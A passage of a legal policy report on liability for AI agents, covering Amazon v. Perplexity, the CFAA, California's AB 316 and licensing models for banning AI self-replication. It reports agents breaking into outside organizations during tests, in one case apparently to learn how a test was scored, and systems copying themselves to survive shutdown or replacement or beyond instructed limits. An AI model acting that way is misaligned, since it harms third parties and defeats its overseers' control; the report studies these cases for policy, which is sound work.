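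Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon returned to the trial court with an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its store directly, the reasoning in the August ruling will not protect Perplexity on that point. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid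 Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). Employees who used Comet on Amazon would themselves be users under the August ruling, and a company is usually responsible for what its employees do at work. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

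Amazon has also begun to address users directly. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reported that people who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent had breached the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent could not see passwords. After the August ruling, it makes sense for Amazon to rely on its conditions of use, since the person who accesses the store is also bound by them.

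The ruling gives developers a reason to connect to websites through the user's machine instead of from their own servers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised them to avoid direct connections to the websites their tools visit. For Comet, this arrangement makes little difference to safety, because the model that chooses each step still runs on Perplexity's servers and Perplexity can turn it off. But a developer that put the whole model on the user's machine would reduce its legal exposure and lose the ability to stop the model.

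### Break-ins that nobody requested

Perplexity's customers had asked the Assistant to shop. The harder cases involve an agent that enters a computer when no user has asked it to, and several happened in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

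Hugging Face clearly had not authorized the entry. Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agents cannot be the offenders, and no customer's request explains what they did. The possible offenders are therefore the developer and the people who work for it. A court might well find that a company accesses a computer when agents under its control do so, particularly if they run on its own servers. The court would still have to find that the company "intentionally" accessed the computer without authorization.

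### Why intent is hard to prove against a developer

Congress chose the word "intentionally" to spare people who enter someone else's files by accident, and a misconfigured test of AI agents can cause that kind of accident. The engineers who set up the test intended the agents to attack only targets inside it.

A prosecutor could reply that Morris did not choose his victims individually either. He wrote a program to enter whatever machines it could reach, and that was enough. But Morris wanted his worm to enter strangers' computers, while a developer that believes its agents are isolated expects them to stay where they are. That belief, even if foolish, is strong evidence against intent. Criminal law sometimes treats a result as intended if the accused knew that it was practically certain. This principle might cover an engineer who knew that a network was open to the internet and that the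 agents would use it, but probably not one who knew only that they might escape.

In an ordinary corporate case, the prosecutor could rely on an employee's intent. American federal law generally makes a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored, his intent could have made OpenAI guilty even if its directors knew nothing about the break-in. If an AI agent does the same thing, there is no guilty employee, because the agent is a tool. As a company gives more of its work to agents, fewer people remain whose intent could make it liable.

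Another federal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person did it directly. It deals with people who commit crimes through others, and a prosecutor might apply it to someone who uses an AI agent. Because it covers only willful conduct, it would apply to an engineer who sent the agent to break into a computer but not to one who failed to contain it.

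OpenAI (2026) reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Learning this a week later does not give the company the intent it lacked during the attack. If its staff had watched the intrusion and let it continue, a prosecutor would have a better case. Even then, criminal law usually punishes a failure to act only when the person had a legal duty to act, and the CFAA does not impose a duty to stop a runaway program.

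The CFAA may not apply to anyone after an AI agent breaks into a computer. Even its damage offenses require either intent to cause damage or intentional unauthorized access, and a victim who sues under the Act must prove a violation of the same provisions. There is a good reason for requiring intent, because Congress wrote the law for intruders, and treating every badly isolated experiment as hacking would discourage companies from testing what their agents can do.

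### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars one defense in civil cases over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, a company whose agent broke into a computer could not escape a negligence claim by showing that the agent had chosen the target itself. The plaintiff would still have to prove every part of the claim, and the law preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. A developer may therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's behavior, although that seems close to the argument the law excludes.

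AB 316 also does not relieve a plaintiff of proving a required mental state. If the plaintiff must prove that a company knowingly caused access to a computer, evidence that its staff knew nothing shows that the plaintiff has failed to prove part of the claim, which is different from a defense based on the machine's autonomy. As a state law, AB 316 cannot change what a prosecutor must prove under the CFAA.

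The requirement of harm also limits how far negligence law can address replication. A system that quietly copied itself onto spare capacity in its developer's own data center might break a replication clause without harming anyone who could sue. The clause would prohibit the copy because of what it might do later, and negligence law generally provides no damages for a risk that has not yet caused injury.

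### Recklessness and reasonable safeguards

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, uses tests of recklessness and reasonable safeguards. Under either test, a prosecutor or plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the developer wanted the agent to break in.

In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. A developer whose agents have escaped before, and who runs them again with the same controls, fits this definition. The weakness of this standard is that it depends on what the developer knew. A company that tests whether its models can copy themselves and records the results creates evidence that it knew of the risk, while a company that never runs the tests can claim it was unaware. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but usually only if the person already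 suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

A reasonable safeguards test does not have this problem, because it compares what the developer did with what a careful developer would have done. If careful developers test for self-copying, a developer's failure to test counts against it. Deciding what is reasonable is difficult in a field where practice changes within months. Jurors who know that an agent escaped may be inclined to think the safeguards were obviously inadequate. A developer could also follow every industry custom and still take too great a risk, because its competitors may be taking the same risk.

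The table applies the ordinary meanings of these tests to a developer whose agent enters a stranger's computer. A bill may define them differently.

| What the developer did | Intentional access | Recklessness | Reasonable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to enter that computer | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Knew that earlier agents had escaped and used the same controls again | Probably not | Probably | Probably failed |
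| Overlooked a network setting that a routine check would have caught | No | No, unless someone knew of the risk | Probably failed |
| Never tested whether the agent could escape | No | Doubtful | Probably failed |
| Used strong controls that the agent defeated in a way no expert had foreseen | No | No | Met |

In the last row, nobody is at fault under any of the tests, though the computer's owner has suffered the same intrusion. Lawmakers could still hold the developer liable, as the law does for some unusually dangerous activities. Liability without fault is easier to defend for compensation than for prison, because the developer chose to run the agent and can insure against the cost. If the developer did everything right, it is hard to see what a criminal sentence would punish.

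### A ban addressed to a machine

The World Economic Forum clause, which forbids AI systems to copy themselves autonomously, clearly describes what should not happen, but as a criminal offense it would leave prosecutors without a defendant. A legislature could in theory write a statute that names an AI system as the offender, since the judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* decided only what "whoever" means in the CFAA. But a system has no money to pay a fine, and deleting one copy does not punish the others in any useful sense.

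The law does sometimes act against things. Courts can order the forfeiture of a ship used for smuggling, and a similar order could authorize officials to seize or delete an unlawful copy. This would help remove copies, but only after they had been made and only if someone could find them. It would not give a developer a reason to prevent the copying.

A replication ban needs to specify a person or company that must prevent copying or be held responsible for it. IDAIS partly does this by expecting developers to show that their systems stay within its red lines. The choice of who is responsible matters because who can prevent a copy depends on where the system runs.

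In a hypothetical case, a florist asks an agent to watch a competitor's prices overnight. While the florist is asleep, the agent finds an unsecured computer in the dentist's office next door and starts a second copy of itself there, which nobody asked it to do. On its face, this is unauthorized access to the dentist's computer, and it breaks any rule that requires a human to approve copying.

If the florist downloaded the model and runs it on her own computer, the developer's servers had no contact with the dentist's computer. The florist's computer did, as the users' computers did in Perplexity's case, but she asked only for prices and did not intend the agent to enter the dentist's computer. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can't use Perplexity's main argument, because its own machines made the connection, but its staff still did not intend the entry. Probably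 no one would have committed an offense under the CFAA in either situation.

The dentist might sue the florist or the developer for the cost of removing the copy. In California, AB 316 would stop both from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the dentist would still have to show that one of them had been careless. In the second version, the developer runs the model and can monitor it, limit its network access and shut it down, so the developer is the obvious party to hold the duty. In the first, the florist controls the machine but may not know that the model can copy itself, so a duty on her to prevent the copy would mean little unless the developer had warned her. The developer can warn her and test the model before release, but cannot switch off her computer.

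The mental state the law requires has to suit the person who holds the duty. Requiring intent would excuse everyone in this example. A recklessness test might catch a developer that had seen the model copy itself in tests and released it without a warning, but it would excuse a florist who knew nothing about the danger. If the florist later finds the second copy and leaves it running because the price reports are good, she has made a choice, but whether the law can hold her responsible for it depends on whether the clause requires a person who discovers an unapproved copy to stop it.

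## An owner's permission and a public authority's permission

In computer crime law, the person who gives permission is usually the person an intrusion would wrong. A company that lets a consultant into its servers gives up only its own right to keep him out. An AI company that lets its system copy itself is in a different position, because a copy that nobody can stop may harm people who have nothing to do with the company. This difference is the basis of an objection to using computer crime law as a template for replication bans:

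1. The law against intrusion protects an owner's right to keep others out of a computer.
2. An owner who consents to an entry waives that right, so the entry wrongs nobody.
3. A replication ban protects third parties, meaning people other than whoever runs the system.
4. The person who runs the system cannot consent on their behalf.
5. That person's approval therefore does not remove the danger, and a ban should not treat it as enough.

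If a householder lets a friend store fireworks in the garage, the friend isn't trespassing, but the permission doesn't make the neighbors' houses any less likely to burn down.

### Whose interests computer crime law protects

The first premise is too narrow, because the CFAA also protects the public. Subsection (a)(1) covers intruders who obtain defense secrets. Damaging a computer carries a heavier penalty if it causes physical injury or threatens public health or safety. A prosecutor can also charge an intruder whom the owner has forgiven.

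This reply does little to weaken the objection, because an owner's permission still takes the act outside these provisions. If a hospital's managers order a technician to wipe its patient records, the damage is not "without authorization", however many patients suffer. The risk to the public makes an intruder's crime more serious, but it does not limit what the owner may permit. An owner's permission also takes an act outside the UK offense of causing serious damage.

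The second premise is true of the entry itself but not of all its consequences. A hospital that lets a marketing firm read its patients' files has authorized the access but may still have wronged the patients. Legislatures have dealt with that kind of wrong through other laws, such as the data protection law that the judges in *Bignell* thought prosecutors should have used. Where requiring the owner's consent could not protect outsiders, lawmakers generally had to add a rule that applied whether or not the owner consented.

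### What a human approval adds

Even if an operator has no right to consent for strangers, a defender of replication clauses can argue that approval is still useful. The main fear is of copies that nobody knows about or can shut down. If a human has to approve each copy, somebody knows that it exists and has to answer for it. Approval would not make the copy any safer, but it would record who is responsible for it, as a signature in a hospital's drug cabinet log records who took a drug.

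This is a good reason to require approval, but the clauses don't require enough to secure the benefit. An engineer can explicitly approve a copy without learning where it will run or whether anyone can stop it. Someone who has to approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them. Accountability deters a large company with a reputation and money to lose, but it deters an anonymous hobbyist much less, and it doesn't deter a person who wants the copy to spread.

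The operator's incentives are also a problem, because a company with a deadline gets the whole benefit of an extra copy but bears only part of the risk. Even a well-informed, honest company may approve copies that the people exposed to them would refuse.

The objection therefore refutes the idea that any human's approval should be enough, but it does not rule out requiring permission, because a law can require it from somebody other than the owner. The activity is still dangerous when a government permits it, but the official who decides has no product to ship and can demand precautions first. American law on drugs and on dangerous pathogens uses this approach in two quite different ways.

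### "Except as authorized" in drug law

21 U.S.C. § 841 makes it a crime, "except as authorized", to knowingly or intentionally make, distribute or dispense a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The consent of the patient or the pills' owner makes no difference. Doctors registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration may prescribe these drugs, but a regulation authorizes a prescription only if the doctor issues it "for a legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of professional practice.

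The government gives doctors a general permission to prescribe, limited by purpose, instead of reviewing each prescription. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court refused to read a purpose limit of this kind into the CFAA.

A year later the Court considered whether a doctor who misjudges that limit is guilty of a crime. Juries in separate trials had convicted two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of unlawful prescribing. Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison and Kahn to 25. Ruan had asked for an instruction that prosecutors must prove he knew his prescriptions were outside his authority. The trial judge refused and told the jury to measure his good faith against generally recognized medical practice, so a jury could convict a doctor who sincerely misunderstood that practice.

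In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both appeal rulings and sent the cases back. Justice Stephen Breyer held that the words "knowingly or intentionally" apply to the lack of authorization as well as to the prescribing. Once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the conduct was unauthorized or intended it to be.

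Breyer reasoned that prescribing is normally useful, so the lack of authorization makes it wrong. He also noted that the regulation was vague and the penalties were severe. A demanding mental-state requirement reduces what the Court called "overdeterrence", the punishment of lawful conduct that is close to the criminal line. The government warned that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric views about their authority. Breyer answered that prosecutors can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, and that juries can judge a doctor's story against the regulation's objective terms.

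In *Van Buren*, the Court protected people whose conduct fell near the law's unclear limits by narrowing what the law forbids. In *Ruan*, it kept the purpose limit and required proof that the accused knew they had exceeded it. The *Ruan* approach would suit a replication law that allows copies only for certain purposes, since an engineer who honestly misread an approval would not be guilty of a crime. It would also excuse everyone in the case of the florist's agent, as the CFAA's intent requirement would.

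Lawmakers might not avoid this result by leaving out the mental state, as most of the replication clauses do. American courts usually read one into a criminal statute that does not mention it. Breyer treated regulatory offenses with only minor penalties differently, so a legislature that wanted to penalize companies without requiring proof of knowledge would be safer with modest fines than with prison.

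Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the appeals court rulings could not stand but rejected Breyer's reasoning. In his opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, he treated authorization as a defense, like duress, that the accused must prove. He would have protected any doctor who believed in good faith that a prescription served a medical purpose. Justice Thomas joined the opinion in full, and Justice Barrett joined all but the part about the burden of proof.

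Alito's view of the burden has some appeal for AI copies, because the operator keeps the approval records and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that no approval existed. But Breyer's rule already addresses most of this concern by requiring the accused to produce some evidence first, and Alito's view could lead to a company being convicted because it had lost a log. The duty to produce evidence comes from a separate section of the drug law, so drafters of a replication law would need to include similar wording.

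Parties still litigated what the phrase "except as authorized" required. In *Ruan v. United States*, an article published by the Cato Institute, a Creighton University law professor wrote that the Supreme Court decision of the same name corrected years of "conflicting and eroding standards" for convicting doctors.

A replication law on this model would register operators and let each one approve copies for legitimate purposes in the ordinary course of its work. The burden would be fairly light, because the regulator would not review individual copies and a cloud service could keep adding instances without waiting for approval. But medicine is a long-established profession whose textbooks and licensing boards define ordinary practice. AI operators have nothing comparable, and engineers disagree about whether an agent should be able to start its own helpers at all. The model also leaves each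 decision with the operator, so it addresses the objection about third-party risk only to the extent that fear of prosecution or of losing its registration makes the operator careful.

### Registration and approval for dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps much closer control of "select agents and toxins", such as the organism that causes anthrax and the poison ricin. Two government agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate unless an exemption applies. The conditions are in the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, and the program's annual report describes the process. A laboratory gets a certificate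 in five steps:

1. It appoints a Responsible Official, who must make sure that it follows the rules.
2. It submits an application that lists the agents, the people who will have access, the work and the rooms.
3. The FBI checks the records of those people and of the official. For most private organizations, it also checks the organization and whoever owns or controls it.
4. Inspectors visit the laboratory to verify the application.
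5. The program issues a certificate that lasts up to three years and covers one site, the listed agents and the listed activities.

The laboratory needs approval before it changes any of these, for example by adding a room or starting a new line of research. Some especially risky experiments also need their own approval.

Sending an agent to another institution requires a separate permission. According to the eCFR's *Transfers*, the recipient must have a certificate that covers the agent, and so must the sender in most cases. The government must authorize the transfer beforehand, and the authorization lasts 30 days but becomes void immediately if any fact behind it changes. The recipient must report the agent's arrival within two business days, and must alert the regulator if it is more than 48 hours late. The regulator therefore knows the agent's origin and destination, and soon learns if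 it goes missing.

Unlike Facebook's letter to Power, the rules also deal with what remains when a permission ends. A laboratory that wants to give up its registration must prove that it has destroyed every agent or transferred it to another registered institution.

People who find a select agent by accident also have duties. If an unregistered clinic identifies one in a patient's sample, it must tell the program and then either register, destroy the sample, or transfer it to a registered laboratory. Under a similar rule for AI, the florist could not have left the second copy of her AI agent running once she found it.

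The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it covered 230 institutions and 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024. It also says that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illnesses among the public since the program began in 2003. In 2024 it received nine reports of lost agents, most of which turned out to be record-keeping errors, and 273 reports of releases, none of which made anyone ill. This record shows that a good deal of research can continue under a system of prior approval. It does not prove that licensing prevented an outbreak, because the program is judging its own work and laboratories have their own reasons to be careful with anthrax.

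### Copies that start and stop all day

Licensing of this kind is slow. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024, fewer than five a week nationwide, and 960 changes to existing registrations. One institution applied in 2019 and was not approved until 2024. In 2025, the program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final inspection report. A busy online service could start more copies of an AI model in an hour than the number of transfers the program approves in a year, and many of those copies would shut down before an official began reviewing an application.

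But the pathogen rules do not require approval for every copy either. A registered laboratory can grow a culture from a thousand bacterial cells to a billion without asking anyone. The inventory rules reflect this. The eCFR's *Records* requires a current inventory of living agents in long-term storage. Toxins do not multiply, so the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* requires laboratories to record how much is left in each vial after every use. Moving an agent between people who work under the same certificate does not count as a transfer, according to a footnote to the health department's version of the transfer rule, reproduced by FindLaw.

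An AI licensing law could use the same distinctions. The right-hand column of the table shows a possible adaptation, which none of the proposals contains.

| Event in a laboratory | Rule for select agents | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A culture grows | No approval for each new cell | An operator adds running copies in a registered data center without further approval |
| A sample goes into long-term storage | Entry in the inventory | The operator logs each stored copy of the weights |
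| A sample moves between people under one certificate | No transfer approval | Weights move between servers at the registered site without further approval |
| A sample goes to another institution | Approval beforehand, valid for 30 days | The operator needs approval before sending weights to another operator |
| The laboratory adds a building | Approval beforehand | The operator needs approval before using another data center |
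| An unregistered clinic identifies an agent | Report it, then register, transfer or destroy it | A person who finds a stray copy reports it and has it deleted |

This would eliminate most of the paperwork for copies that start and stop all day. But it would also let an agent start another instance of itself inside a registered data center, for any reason, without breaking the licensing rule. A regulator might accept that because the operator can shut the instance down, but the Beijing clause, read strictly, would forbid it.

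The site's boundary would be harder to set than a laboratory's. A select agent certificate can cover a room, a building or a group of buildings, and pathogens stay there unless somebody carries them out. Cloud companies, however, move work between data centers in different cities to save money or cope with a failure. A certificate for one data center would need constant amendments, while an inspector could learn very little about where a copy was from a certificate that covered a whole network.

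Inventories would also be less reliable. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would reveal a missing vial. Living agents pose a milder form of this problem, since a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more, but the thief still has to carry something out of the building. Weights can leave over a network, so an AI regulator would have to inspect records of network traffic as well as lists of files.

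Licensing would be least effective for models whose weights are already public, because the regulator would have no complete list of sites to inspect. Publishing weights amounts to transferring them to everyone, so the regulator would have to act beforehand, as it would for a transfer to another institution.

### Registration in the Beijing statement

The scientists who met in Beijing for IDAIS proposed a ban on unapproved copying and also called for countries to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They said registration should give governments "visibility" into the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers" to limit the distribution and operation of dangerous models.

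Like the list of select agents, the thresholds place the burden only on the most dangerous items. But the Beijing statement describes something closer to registration than licensing. It does not mention a government power to refuse registration or a requirement that developers get permission before sending the weights elsewhere. Registration would also cover the model and its training, whereas a select agent certificate covers a place, the work there and the people with access. A regulator could therefore know that a model existed without knowing how many copies there were or who was running them. The "levers" might fill these gaps, but the statement does not describe them.

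The statement also does not connect its two forms of control. The government keeps the register, but the replication clause requires only the approval of a "human", who need not have any connection with the registered model. The select agent rules connect the two through the Responsible Official, whom the government has vetted and whose name is on the certificate.

Governments can already restrict where AI products go. In early June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking capabilities, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The department had removed them by 9 July, while Reuters reported that China was considering its own controls. Export controls restrict who receives a product abroad, so they would not limit how many copies an American company runs at home. Their quick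 removal also shows that a government can change what it permits faster than a company could build a data center to comply.

A government also has its own interests. It may want to keep its companies ahead of foreign rivals or to get copies for its armed forces, and it answers mainly to people inside its borders. If an approved copy could spread to computers in other countries, the people there would have had no more say in the approval than the operator's neighbors have when the approval is purely private. IDAIS tried to address this by making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. That would put pressure on a government that wants to export, but much less on one that wants the copies for itself.

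## Drafting a replication clause and testing it on cases

Even a licensing law must define which copies are unlawful. The three drafts below are illustrations written for this report, and no legislature or campaign has proposed them. In each, "copy" covers both stored and running copies.

- Draft A: An AI system must not copy itself without explicit human approval.
- Draft B: An AI system must not copy itself by getting past a technical control meant to prevent the copying.
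- Draft C: An AI system must not make or keep a copy of itself except under a consent that its operator recorded beforehand. The consent must name the operator and state how many copies may exist at one time, where they may be, how long each may last and when the consent expires. The operator may withdraw it early. If the system makes or keeps a copy outside such a consent, the operator commits an offense if it was reckless about that risk.

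Draft A resembles the Beijing and Seoul clauses, but it bans only the act of copying and does not cover what a system is able to do. In *Lennon*, the judges had to decide how much email a company had implicitly agreed to receive. Draft A avoids that kind of question by requiring explicit approval.

Draft B follows the code-based reading by counting only technical limits, which settles the question *Van Buren* left open in footnote 8. The reason for the copy is irrelevant, as purpose is under the gates test in that case.

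Draft C adapts the UK rule that consent covers a particular kind of access. It limits the number of copies because the Morris worm did its damage by making too many. It requires an expiry date because permission may otherwise last until somebody clearly withdraws it, as Facebook had to do with Power Ventures. Its recklessness test applies to the operator, whereas the AI Agent Accountability Act covers operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

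### Six cases

The table assumes that the AI system does the copying itself and that, unless otherwise noted, the operator has recorded a consent under Draft C that fits its ordinary work. "Breach" means that the copy breaks the rule. Under Draft C, the operator is guilty only if it was also reckless.

| Case | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adds instances of itself to a commercial service as demand rises | Breach, unless approval of the service covers its copies | No breach | No breach within the recorded limits |
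| An agent backs up its own weights every night | Breach, unless a human approved the backups | No breach | No breach within the recorded limits |
| An approved copy keeps running after its task ends | Probably no breach | No breach | Breach once the copy's recorded time runs out |
| The user approves a copy on a host's machine, and the host forbids it | No breach | Breach only if the system gets past the host's technical control | No breach if the consent lists the host's machine |
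| Copies keep running after the operator withdraws approval | Probably no breach | No breach | Breach |
| Fudan University researchers instruct a system to replicate | No breach | No breach | Breach only if the researchers recorded no suitable consent |

Drafts A and B do not cover copies that run for too long, because both regulate only the moment of copying. A legislature could add "or keep running" to Draft A, but a court would then need to know when the approval ended. If the person who approved the copy never set an end, a judge would have to infer one from the task, which would bring back the kind of inquiry that the word "explicit" was supposed to avoid.

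The host's case exposes a gap in Draft C, because an operator could list a host's machines in its consent even though the host had refused. Under *Power Ventures*, the host could rely on the CFAA after giving clear notice, but Draft C would not protect it. Drafters could fix this by making consent valid for a place only if whoever controls the machines there has agreed.

Withdrawing consent under Draft C makes the remaining copies unlawful but does not shut them down. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Draft C does not require companies to keep the technical means to do so, though its recklessness test could have a similar effect. An operator that knowingly allows copies in a place where it cannot turn them off has accepted the risk that they will keep running after it withdraws consent.

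### The Fudan University experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the best-known tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They told two systems to replicate themselves on the machine the systems were already using. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 succeeded in nine, and neither ever refused.

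The group's later, larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems ten times each. The group chose models with downloadable weights, because a copy that relied on a company's server would stop if the company turned the server off.

The researchers told each system to make a running copy of itself in a container, an isolated environment that works much like a separate computer. They gave it the credentials to obtain the container but no instructions on how to make the copy. Systems with larger models had two hours, and the rest had 40 minutes. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to requests.

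Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once. The two most successful, built on Mistral Large and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each did so in seven of ten trials. A system built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. Systems whose models scored higher on a general test of ability tended to copy themselves more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

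Each of the eleven successful systems would probably breach a ban on the ability to replicate, such as the IDAIS clause. An instruction gives a system a reason to copy itself, not the ability to do so, and a system that has copied itself when asked is still able to do it unasked.

Draft A gives the opposite result, because the researchers explicitly asked for every copy. The 2024 paper's title claims that AI systems have "surpassed" the red line. That claim is therefore defensible if the line concerns ability, but wrong if it concerns copying without approval.

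A developer could object that the researchers assisted the systems by supplying credentials and a machine. The objection is fair under the Beijing wording, since the main trials did not show that a system could obtain a new machine without help. But the systems did the rest of the work themselves, and a person who misplaced a password could supply the same help by accident.

The trials also show how hard it would be for a developer to prove that its system cannot replicate. A system that succeeds in copying itself 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9^10). Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may therefore have been able to replicate. A regulator enforcing a capability ban would need to decide how many failures were enough and how hard the testers had to try.

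Stuart Russell has proposed banning attempts as well. Pan and colleagues quote him in the 2025 paper as arguing that even failed attempts "indicate unacceptable intent". That reasoning works for a system that tries to copy itself unprompted, but in the main Fudan trials, an attempt mostly showed that the system followed instructions.

Two further demonstrations are harder tests of Draft A. The 2024 study considered a scenario in which a bad actor adds code that detects a shutdown and tells the system to replicate itself first. The system did so, and its copy survived. Draft A would permit this copy because a human had explicitly ordered it, even though the copy was meant to defeat a shutdown.

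In the 2025 study, a system read that a new version would permanently replace it because of the risk of self-replication. The researchers told it to try to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade, but did not mention copying. It copied itself to another server. Draft A covers this copy because nobody explicitly approved it, though a lawyer for the operator could argue that the instruction left few other ways to succeed. The study tested one model with a prompt that encouraged survival, so it is weak evidence of how often systems would do this in ordinary use.

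*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". The 2025 Fudan study supported the claim that models can replicate autonomously, while RepliBench, which tests the necessary skills separately, suggested that they still fell short. Neither study showed a system sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The review covered only studies found by August 2025, so its rating excludes newer work.

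*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates from zero to 33 percent, excluding refusals, for models that had to get past another machine's security to copy their own weights. Unlike the copies in the main Fudan trials, these would breach Draft B if the security was meant to prevent such copying. They would still comply with Draft A if a human had explicitly ordered them.

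### Draft A and ordinary copying

Draft A arguably does not apply when an ordinary scaling program adds instances to a cloud service, or when a backup program saves the weights every night, because the AI system is not copying itself. But if an agent manages its own service, each new instance is a copy it made of itself. Whether Draft A applies would then depend on which program gave the command, even if the same copies ended up on the same machines.

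*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models as agents that managed their own services, with ten trials per model in each of two settings. In one setting, the agent had to keep its request queue and response time at healthy levels. The instructions did not mention copying, but the agent could add instances of itself.

The researchers measured the "overuse rate", the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. For example, a trial counts as overuse if the agent needs two extra copies and makes six.

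Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 72B both copied themselves in every trial. Claude never made more copies than necessary and made 20 in all, while Qwen made more than necessary every time, for a total of 66. Draft A does not distinguish between the two agents under either a strict or a loose reading. Under the strict reading, both broke the rule in all ten trials because nobody had explicitly approved any copies. If the instruction to keep the service healthy counts as approval, both complied in all ten.

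The results are limited evidence of dangerous behavior. The instructions did not say how many copies were enough, so models that made too many were not disobeying. The Claude models also ran on outside servers, so their copies were more instances of the agent service and did not include the weights. Draft A would still apply to them as running copies.

Behavior under normal conditions was also a poor guide to behavior under pressure. In the other setting, an automated process kept shutting down instances while the agent tried to keep its service available, and Claude Sonnet 4's overuse rate rose from zero to 90 percent. An operator that had tested the model only under ordinary demand might have approved automatic scaling without expecting the overuse.

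Requiring a person to approve each copy would give the operator more control but would be slow. Suppose a service starts 2,000 instances a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. The reviews would take almost 17 hours, and demand might have fallen before a reviewer reached a request. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A reviewer who relied on such a system might approve whatever it recommended.

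The best defense of Draft A is that one approval can cover many copies. A manager who sets a service to run between 20 and 400 instances and orders nightly backups has explicitly approved up to 400 instances and every nightly backup. Courts would not have to rely on implied approval, and the service could scale without delay.

This makes Draft A workable, but it does not require the manager to set a maximum number of copies. "Add as many as you need" is equally explicit, and an order for nightly backups with no end date would approve 365 stored copies in a year. Draft A also does not require any supervision after approval. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica "without human supervision". A copy could meet that definition and still comply with Draft A because somebody had approved it months earlier.

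### Draft B and missing controls

Draft B interferes little with ordinary scaling and backup, since neither normally involves getting past a control. For the same reason, it offers no protection if the operator has not installed a control. An agent with permission to add instances could make thousands without breaching the draft.

A written instruction would not help either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the first test after telling the agents that they were "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources", meaning the shared machines that ran the service. o4-mini then copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, still did so in nine. According to the paper's text, the Claude models stopped replicating entirely, but its results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still copying itself in every trial.

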